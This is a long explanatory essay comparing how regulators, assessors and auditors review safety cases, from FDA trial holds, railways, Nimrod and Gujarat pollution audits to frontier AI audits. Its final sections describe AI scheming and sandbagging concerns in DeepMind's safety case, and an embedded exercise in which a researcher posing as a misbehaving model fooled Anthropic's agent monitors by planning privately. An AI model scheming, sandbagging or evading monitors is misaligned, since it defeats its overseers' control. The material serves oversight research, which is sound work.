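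| Existing chemical site | Operation continues | The authority must find a serious deficiency and prohibit operation | Deficient sites may keep running |
| New drug trial | The trial may start after 30 days | FDA must impose a hold | Flawed trials may start |
| Drug trial on hold | The trial stays stopped | The sponsor must answer the objections, then FDA must lift the hold | Corrected trials queue |

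FDA has recently been very short of staff. It cut 3,500 jobs in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025), and still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). BioSpace cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies which found that FDA was nevertheless approving new drugs at an average pace in 2025. That is reassuring about approvals, but it is little evidence about how well the 30-day rule is working. A company cannot sell a new drug until FDA approves it, so a shortage of reviewers there would show up as late decisions. If reviewers miss a flaw in a trial application, the trial still starts on time, and the statistics don't show the mistake.

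The 30-day limit also moves some of the work to before the sponsor files, so it understates how long the whole process takes. Karim Mikhail, who heads the biologics centre, wrote in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors fear holds and are unsure what FDA needs, so they routinely submit too much data. They can seek advice beforehand, but he conceded that the advice system cannot meet demand. In September 2026, FDA (2026) launched a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and FDA reviews sections as they become ready. Wicks (2026) observed in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot is more about changing what comes before the 30-day review than about speeding up the review itself.

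### The same flawed case under two defaults

Suppose a company files a safety case for a new chemical process. The case relies on a backup cooling pump, but the backup shares a power supply with the main pump, so one electrical fault would disable both. The regulator is overloaded, so its specialist doesn't open the file until day 120 and finds the flaw on day 130. The company then needs 60 days to install a separate supply, and the specialist needs 10 more to check it.

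If the law requires acceptance, the plant starts on day 200 with the flaw corrected, so it never runs without a working backup. But a company with a sound case would also have waited until day 130, with no gain in safety.

If the regulator instead has 30 days to object, the plant starts on day 30 and runs with the flaw for 100 days. The specialist then finds the flaw and orders the plant to stop, and it restarts on day 200. A company with a sound case starts on day 30 and never has to stop.

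Under COMAH, a new site would wait until day 130 for the authority's conclusions. If the authority considered the shared power supply a serious deficiency, it would have to prohibit operation until the company fixed it. If it considered the flaw real but not serious, the plant could start on day 130 while the authority pressed for a repair.

The choice between the first two depends partly on how many cases are flawed. If one case in ten is flawed, then for every ten cases, required acceptance prevents 100 days of flawed operation and delays the nine sound projects by a total of 900 days. It is the better default only if a day of flawed operation does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as a day's delay to a sound project. In general, if a share *p* of cases is flawed, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one case in six is flawed, roughly the share that NOPSEMA turns down, the threshold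 falls to five.

In this calculation, the length of the backlog does not affect which default is better, because a longer backlog increases the losses from both in the same proportion. More reviewers would reduce the losses from either default, but would not by themselves show which is better.

Many flaws are not dangerous enough to meet the threshold of nine. If a day of sound operation is worth £100,000, a day of flawed operation has to cause expected losses of more than £900,000. For an accident costing £2 billion, that means a daily chance of more than about one in 2,200, or roughly 4% over the 100 days. The calculation counts a pound lost to delay the same as a pound lost to an accident. The ALARP test gives safety more weight, and a legislator who did the same would set the threshold lower. The example also assumes that the specialist eventually reads the file. If nobody does, the flawed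 plant runs until an inspection or an accident reveals the problem.

### The arguments for each default

The main argument for making operators wait is that some accidents cannot be undone. Stopping a plant on day 130 does not help anyone who died on day 90. Even an orderly stop can harm the people involved. When the FDA suspends a running trial, participants normally have to stop taking the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Waiting also makes a shortage of reviewers visible, because companies stuck in a queue will complain, though they may ask for laxer reviews instead of more reviewers.

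The argument for letting operators start is that delay harms them and their customers much more than it harms the regulator. A regulator that loses nothing by waiting can keep asking questions. A deadline forces it to decide which objections matter, and if about nine in ten applications raise no serious objection, it can concentrate on the rest. For drugs, delay also means that patients wait longer for a treatment that might help them. Sponsors can also go elsewhere. Fierce Biotech reported that the biotech company Denali still intended to apply for a trial in Europe after FDA put a hold on its planned first-stage trial in December 2025.

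This default needs a regulator that can act quickly. During the 1987 rulemaking, one commenter asked FDA to delay any hold until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, except where the safety or rights of participants were at stake. FDA refused because its reviewers had so little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. A division head can therefore stop a trial by telephone. NOPSEMA, by contrast, must give 30 days' notice before it withdraws acceptance of a platform's safety case. That delay is tolerable partly because NOPSEMA examined the case before the platform started operating.

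It also needs an operation that is limited and easy to stop. A first-stage drug trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part, and doctors watch them closely. The FDA does not apply the same default to selling the drug to the public. The EU's new powers and several US bills to block releases would treat AI models differently. How easily a model can be stopped depends largely on how its developer releases it. The developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

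When FDA lets its 30-day deadline pass without comment and a trial starts, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or had not finished reading. FDA's internal rules reduce this problem by requiring every discipline to file a review, even if some reviews arrive after the trial could have started. Without such a rule, a regulator could let cases through unread, and operators might still present its silence as a sign of approval.

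## What does an operator rely on when an independent assessor gives an opinion?

An independent assessor has to write down a judgement, whereas a regulator may let a deadline pass without responding. People who rely on the assessor's opinion, as Australia's offshore regulator relies on a validator's statement, rarely repeat the work behind it. They need to know what the assessor examined, whether the assessor was competent and what the assessor stood to lose by criticising the operator.

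### How a European railway company uses an assessor

Suppose a train company wants to replace the door controls on its trains with new software. Under the European Commission's railway regulation, as amended in 2015, it has to weigh these points when it decides whether the change is significant enough to need an independent assessment:

- the worst credible result if the new system fails;
- how new the technology is, both to the industry and to the company;
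- how complex the change is;
- whether the company could monitor the system in use and intervene;
- whether it could go back to the old system;
- what other recent safety-related changes it has made without judging them significant.

The final criterion makes it harder for a company to avoid assessment by splitting a large change into several small ones. If the company decides that a change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify that decision.

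Software that could open a door at full speed would probably count as significant. The company must then bring in its assessor (an "assessment body" in the regulation) at the earliest appropriate stage. To show that each risk is acceptable, the company can apply a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk directly. The assessor must not dictate which method the company uses.

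When a company estimates risk directly, the regulation sets numerical targets for how often its electronic systems may fail. If a failure could directly cause an accident that kills one person or a few, the company can stop reducing the risk once it has shown that the failure happens no more than once in ten million operating hours. If a failure could directly kill many people, the target is once in a billion hours. For a company whose trains run a million hours a year, the first target allows one failure every ten years on average, and the second allows one every thousand years. The company must also follow recognised quality processes to control programming errors, because these do not occur at random the way failures of worn-out parts do.

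The assessor works mainly from the company's documents. It has to understand the change thoroughly, examine how the company manages safety and quality, and check that the company applied those processes to the new doors. Its report has to give the plan, scope and limitations of the assessment, so a reader can see what the assessor did not examine. The report also has to list the checks the assessor made, any breaches of the regulation it found, its recommendations and its conclusions.

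### Who declares the change safe

The company grants safety acceptance itself, and it may disagree with the assessor's report if it documents its reasons. It then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. The declaration would not cover a hazard that neither the company nor the assessor noticed.

Some changes, such as a new type of train, also need the national safety authority's permission before they enter service. The authority has to accept the company's declaration, and cannot ask for further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate "the existence of a substantial safety risk". That may be difficult to do without those checks. An offshore regulator, by contrast, can refuse a case because its demonstration is weak. The organisations that certify compliance with European technical rules can also reject a railway company's declaration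 if they document their doubts about its assumptions or results.

Once a company has accepted a system through this process, no other assessment body that later assesses the same system may call the first report into question. A company can reuse the report elsewhere only if the system will operate under the same conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk are equivalent. These rules spare manufacturers from repeating the work in every country, but they make an overly generous first opinion hard to overturn.

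The arrangement therefore depends heavily on who may act as an assessor. An assessment body must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, and have expertise in risk analysis, the relevant parts of the railway and auditing management systems. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the aim is a similar quality of assessment across the EU. If a national body recognises an assessor instead of accrediting it, the recognition generally lasts no more than five years, and the national body must check the assessor periodically during that time. A company whose assessment does not need to be accepted in other countries may, with the authority's agreement, use an assessor that meets fewer of the requirements, but the assessor must still be competent, independent and impartial.

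Under the regulation, the company remains responsible for the risk assessment even if it hires an assessor. The regulation leaves civil liability to other laws, so whether the company could recover its losses from a careless assessor would depend on their contract and on national law.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover and calls for an independent assessment. It does not specify how safely the vehicle must drive. An assessor who finds that a case meets the standard has judged the argument and its evidence, but has not certified that the vehicle will stay below a particular accident rate. A city or insurer relying on that opinion would still have to decide what accident rate to accept.

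### Safety auditors in British defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses independent opinions, but the auditor reports to the customer buying the equipment. The ministry's safety standard defines an independent safety auditor as a person or team from an independent organisation who checks whether safety activities follow the plan and are effective, and whether their results are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". A ministry contract document for a mobile air surveillance system gives this definition. On that project, the auditor had to be independent of the ministry's project team, its suppliers and the contractors who gave it technical support on safety.

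The definition covers the substance of the safety work as well as the paperwork, but it gives the auditor no power to stop a project. David (2012), a safety consultant, explained in *Challenges for MoD ISAs* that authority and responsibility stay with the auditor's customer. He also distinguished auditing from giving advice. The distinction matters because an adviser who helps to design a fix may later have to judge whether it is good enough. Some projects may have no auditor, since the Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, a guide for project teams, lists the auditor as a committee member only "if appointed".

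### The adviser who signed without reading

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

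BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had not read them carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".

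The adviser's signature therefore gave the project team confidence in work that neither the team nor the adviser had checked. Nobody had properly defined QinetiQ's role, and Haddon-Cave blamed QinetiQ for never clarifying it. He also blamed the project team for failing to appoint a proper independent adviser to audit the case. A European railway assessor has to list its checks and the limits of its assessment. A similar requirement might have exposed the problem, because QinetiQ would have had to state which reports it had read.

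QinetiQ also had a commercial reason to be agreeable. According to David's summary of the review, the company was anxious to stay on good terms with the project team and not lose business. Its predecessor was a government agency that gave the ministry independent advice. The government split that agency in two in 2001 to create QinetiQ as part of a partial privatisation, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*.

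Commercial pressure was probably not the only cause. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and an adviser with no business to lose could have shared it. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have challenged that assumption. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that personnel at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case and that very few knew it existed.

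He also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint about railways to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor who checks only that a company held every required meeting and filled in every form can miss an error in its safety argument.

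### What changed after the Nimrod Review

Haddon-Cave recommended that the military write its own safety cases rather than simply hire a better adviser. He also recommended giving a major role to the people who operate and maintain the aircraft, and renaming the documents "risk cases" so that nobody began by assuming safety. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, one of the most significant results was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for defence aviation.

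The ministry also tried to make its auditors more critical. David reported that by 2012 it expected "hard questions" from them, and that projects had ended contracts with auditors they did not consider challenging enough. That reverses the incentive QinetiQ faced, but it works only if the customer wants to hear criticism, and a project team under pressure to deliver an aircraft on time may not.

Safety cases still had problems under independent regulation. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* acknowledges that they were too often stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim. In September 2022, the authority removed its requirement for yearly independent assurance of a "live" safety case (Military Aviation Authority, *Transitional Arrangements of the RA 1200 Series*, 2022).

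### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The Nimrod case cannot show how much it matters who pays the assessor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. The auditors measured factory pollution rather than judging safety cases, but they faced a similar conflict of interest.

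Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

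Many auditors appeared to be charging too little to have done the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it gave most of them only a cursory review.

Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

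- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

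Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors under the new system also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found more truthful reports under the new system, so the difference did not come merely from hiring more honest firms. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work.

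The plants then cut their pollution. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A truthful report gave those plants a reason to cut pollution only because the regulator might punish them for the emissions it showed.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. They estimated that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor would therefore have made more money by accepting the higher fee and still inventing readings, unless the repeat visits exposed it. Repeat visits alone might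 also have failed, because a reputation for leniency would still have helped an auditor win business from plants.

Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, and they faced severe penalties, yet their reports were badly unreliable. The experiment shows that certification and limits on repeat business can fail when the client chooses the auditor and hardly anyone checks the work, which is a warning for any system that relies mainly on accreditation. It does not show that opinions on European railways are equally unreliable, because those railways have additional protections, including periodic checks on assessors.

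Repeat visits are easier for pollution than for safety cases, because a second team can take another water sample and compare the two numbers. Two experts can disagree about a safety argument without either being dishonest, and there may be no measurement that settles the disagreement.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes that auditors verify an AI company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Private organisations would do most of the auditing because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits.

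Auditors would ultimately have to assess the whole company, because a favourable report on one model can mislead people about the rest. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot and a more dangerous model that only its staff can use. It might also weaken a filter or give the audited model a new tool after the auditors leave. Anyone who steals a model can run it without the safeguards the auditors tested.

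The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an opinion deserves. Brundage and his co-authors describe the cost estimates in the table as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
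| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training records, safety cases, records of decisions and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
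| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, using several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's review of a report by the AI company Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the report covered the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work.

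The assurance level affects what someone can reasonably do with the result. An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An insurer could use that finding to judge the risk from that model, but not the company's security or its unreleased models. An AAL-2 auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither statement would be equivalent to a railway company's declaration that it had controlled every identified hazard.

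Opinions about AI also go out of date faster. A railway company can reuse an assessment if the system and its operating conditions stay the same, but an AI company may change a model's software or instructions within days. The proposal therefore asks auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends. A material change would automatically downgrade the certification until the auditors had reviewed the change. There is not yet agreement on how large a change should trigger that review.

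### What auditors would be allowed to see

A company can make an audit meaningless by controlling what the auditor sees. For higher levels of assurance, auditors may need a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out what would happen if the safeguards failed. They may also need internal risk assessments, incident reports, records of how the company used its computing power, and private interviews with staff. At AAL-2, auditors would investigate whether a model deliberately performs badly in tests for dangerous capabilities.

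Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some of this material, because a leaked model could be dangerous as well as commercially valuable. Under the proposal, auditors would work on company premises or use monitored devices, and accept legal liability if they disclose secrets. They could also run tests in a secure computing environment that hides the test questions from the company and the model's internal workings from the auditors. The software project OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

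If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw a negative conclusion. Company staff could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors would record any serious disagreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary. Every report would have to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Anyone who read only the summary would still have to trust that the confidential part supported it.

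### Would the AI proposal prevent the same failures?

The proposal addresses the Nimrod failure fairly well at AAL-2. Auditors at that level would check most or all parts of the company's safety case and interview people who know how it works in practice. A competent auditor who did this for the Nimrod would probably have noticed that BAE had left many of the hazards unresolved. The requirement to explain the scope and reasoning would also make it harder to sign a report that nobody had read.

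AAL-1 offers much weaker protection. Its auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they could repeat a false claim in good faith. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, whereas BAE deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. AAL-2 auditors might catch such an omission if the documents they examined contained the evidence, but AAL-2 does not guarantee that they would.

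The proposal does less to address the problem that Gujarat exposed. It would ban payment that depends on the result, require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company directly. It would also restrict consulting work and impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors. These are sensible precautions, but a company could still choose and pay its auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, and the money would have to come from someone else only at AAL-3.

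Brundage and his co-authors recognise that an auditor with a guaranteed fee may still soften its findings to win the next contract. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. In other industries, independence rules often treat a client as a concern once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply with only a few frontier AI companies. The levels that auditors can provide soonest therefore keep the payment arrangement that Gujarat had to replace.

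Paying auditors from a central fund would not be enough if companies still decided which auditors got access. AI evaluators often depend on a company's goodwill for access to its models, and losing that access could hurt them as much as losing a fee. A closer equivalent to the Gujarat system would have an outside body choose the auditor and require the company to give it access. Random selection would be difficult at first because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them own shares in AI companies.

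The proposal's nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat visits is an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. It could examine completed audits, have a second team repeat some of them, and revoke an auditor's accreditation. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, repeating one in five at random would add about $200,000 to the average cost. The second team could establish whether the first had run its tests properly and reported the results honestly, but it would be much harder to establish whether those tests justified the company's claim that the model was safe.

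## What does review achieve when nobody has to follow it?

If nobody relies on an auditor's opinion, it is only advice, and the company can carry on as before. Two American nuclear safety bodies have given advice for decades without the power to close a plant or refuse a licence. Their advice still has some force because the public can read it and, in one case, a cabinet member has to answer it.

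### Publishing advice on reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards consists of up to 15 outside experts who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States. They examine licence applications and proposed safety standards, then write to the commission with their conclusions. The commission may license a reactor over their objections.

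The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, went against its advisory committee in 1956. A group of companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental fast reactor near Detroit. The committee said there was too little evidence that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit, which the Supreme Court later upheld. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. From then on, the committee had to review every application for a power reactor, and its reports had to be public unless they contained classified information.

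Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt, so the accident does not show whether the committee was right about the site.

Once a report is public, opponents of a reactor can cite it at a licensing hearing, and members of Congress can ask why the commission disregarded it. An applicant who expects this has a reason to address the committee's concerns early. In March 2020, for example, the committee raised a problem with a small reactor designed by NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. In some accidents, water could boil off and condense elsewhere without the boron. If that water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction might restart.

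NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix with the returning water. In July the committee reported that operators recovering from an accident could still push boron-poor water into the core, but it supported approval. The NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation the next month. The committee's advice probably improved the design, although the NRC's staff were reviewing it at the same time and might have raised the problem themselves.

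### Making the Energy Secretary reply

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees plants that make and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy runs these plants, and the NRC does not license most of them. Congress created the board in 1988, after serious safety problems became known across the weapons complex. Its five members can hold hearings, demand documents and send staff into the plants, but they cannot order the department to do anything.

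Instead, the law sets out a public exchange. The board sends the Energy Secretary a draft recommendation for comment, then publishes the final version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm or revise its advice, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the Secretary accepts it, the department must write an implementation plan, and must report to Congress if the work takes more than a year. The board's recommendation also goes to the President if the board believes there is an imminent or severe threat to the public.

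The Secretary can still refuse, but a senior official must then put the reasons on the record, where the board's engineers can dispute them and Congress, which controls the department's budget, can read them. If the Secretary accepts, the department has to work to a plan with dates, so outsiders can tell when it falls behind.

Secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations but have been slower to carry them out. When weapons production stopped at the end of the Cold War, the department left plutonium in tanks, pipes and containers never meant for long storage. In 1994 the board recommended making the most dangerous material safe within two to three years and the rest within eight. The department accepted the recommendation but fell so far behind that the board issued another in 2000. The Hanford site in Washington state finished stabilising its plutonium in 2004, about two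 years after the original target. The department might have done this without the board, but there would have been no published target to measure its progress against.

In 2019 the Secretary rejected a recommendation about protecting workers from a large release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department considered its existing and planned improvements sufficient. The board repeated its recommendation and the department rejected it again, after which the procedure had no further steps.

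The board also depends on being able to see inside the plants. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to facilities, staff and documents. The board objected publicly, and the following year Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access.

### Outside reviewers examine Google DeepMind's argument

Reviewers of frontier AI have mostly had no legal right of access and no right to a reply. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, published in April 2026, had less contact with the developer than most. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, machine learning and AI governance, but for some it was their first safety case. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise,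 the reviewers worked from published documents.

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has two steps. The first is the premise that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. The second step uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both steps are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. DeepMind therefore does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

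According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers' first difficulty was working out what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold, which was a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

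The case also left unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and filters. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Google Cloud. A model with tools and access to those systems could do far more damage than one answering questions in a laboratory. The case gave no expiry condition, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities. DeepMind was presumably trying to improve some of them, since situational awareness makes a model more useful.

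The reviewers then searched the argument for specific doubts, or defeaters. Two reviewers each took one branch of it, then criticised the other's work. One defeater was that Gemini might have deliberately done badly in the tests (sandbagging), which DeepMind had not ruled out. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and maintained that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

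### Counterexamples to the main premise

DeepMind justified requiring such skilled stealth by comparing the model with its own staff. It argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind said its evidence for this was threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper and considered the point an intuitive analogy.

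Two software failures have been offered as counterexamples to the claim that causing serious damage takes exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through the company's normal controls and caused the damage within minutes or hours.

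Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm. CrowdStrike still casts doubt on the premise, because if an honest mistake can pass review and cause billions of dollars in losses, a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake might pass too. Making such a change may not take the stealth of the most skilled humans.

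The reviewers were less critical of the tests. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked high-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. They gave these verdicts in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

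### Did the case or its review affect a release?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. They judged it by the standard for a document that supports a deployment decision, which an exploratory paper would naturally fail to meet. The gaps they found are serious if DeepMind relied on the case, but if it did not, readers can learn little from the review about how DeepMind made its decision.

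The published review ends with recommendations and does not describe any change DeepMind made to the case or to the model's use. Its main achievement was to make the weaknesses public, so the next developer to write a safety case like this knows what critics will ask. A regulator with acceptance powers could have sent the case back early. The reviewers say they might have done this themselves if they had been working closely with DeepMind, because it was obvious early on that definitions were missing. Instead, they spent time reconstructing information DeepMind may already have had.

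They also worried that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. DeepMind had exposed itself to this review by being more open than most developers, and a company that published nothing would have avoided it. American reactor applicants do not have that option, because their applications must by law go to the advisory committee.

### METR's access to Anthropic

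METR, a nonprofit, has had much closer contact with a developer. It has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, beginning with a pilot in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the pilot as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy, and published an internal review alongside METR's. The company gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, and METR agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

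The terms of review have varied since then. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but it tells us less about what a reviewer would feel free to write next time, knowing that the company could block publication.

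METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies' internal use of AI. According to the report, the participating companies had no right to approve it, unlike in some earlier arrangements. METR still warned that the exercise, a pilot, was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Three weeks inside the company

In March 2026 METR went beyond reading documents when one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. METR says someone at Anthropic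 suggested the exercise.

Rein played the role of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), but he planned in private. Monitors that also covered his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately. Anthropic can often read the text in which a model works through a problem, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did. That conclusion would weaken if a model could plan without leaving readable notes.

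The exercise found specific faults that Anthropic could fix, and the company has fixed some of them, according to a summary on 4o4-ai.pages.dev. METR's view, according to the same summary, is that none of the faults severely undermined the major claims at issue. This is probably the clearest example of METR's advice leading to a practical change at Anthropic. A specific finding, such as "this monitor fails when an agent does the following", is much easier to act on than a complaint that an argument lacks rigour.

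However, a review can find faults without confirming that they were fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing the equivalent systems at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes in a list of related reports.

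### A conclusion the evidence did not support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, and for any weaker model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

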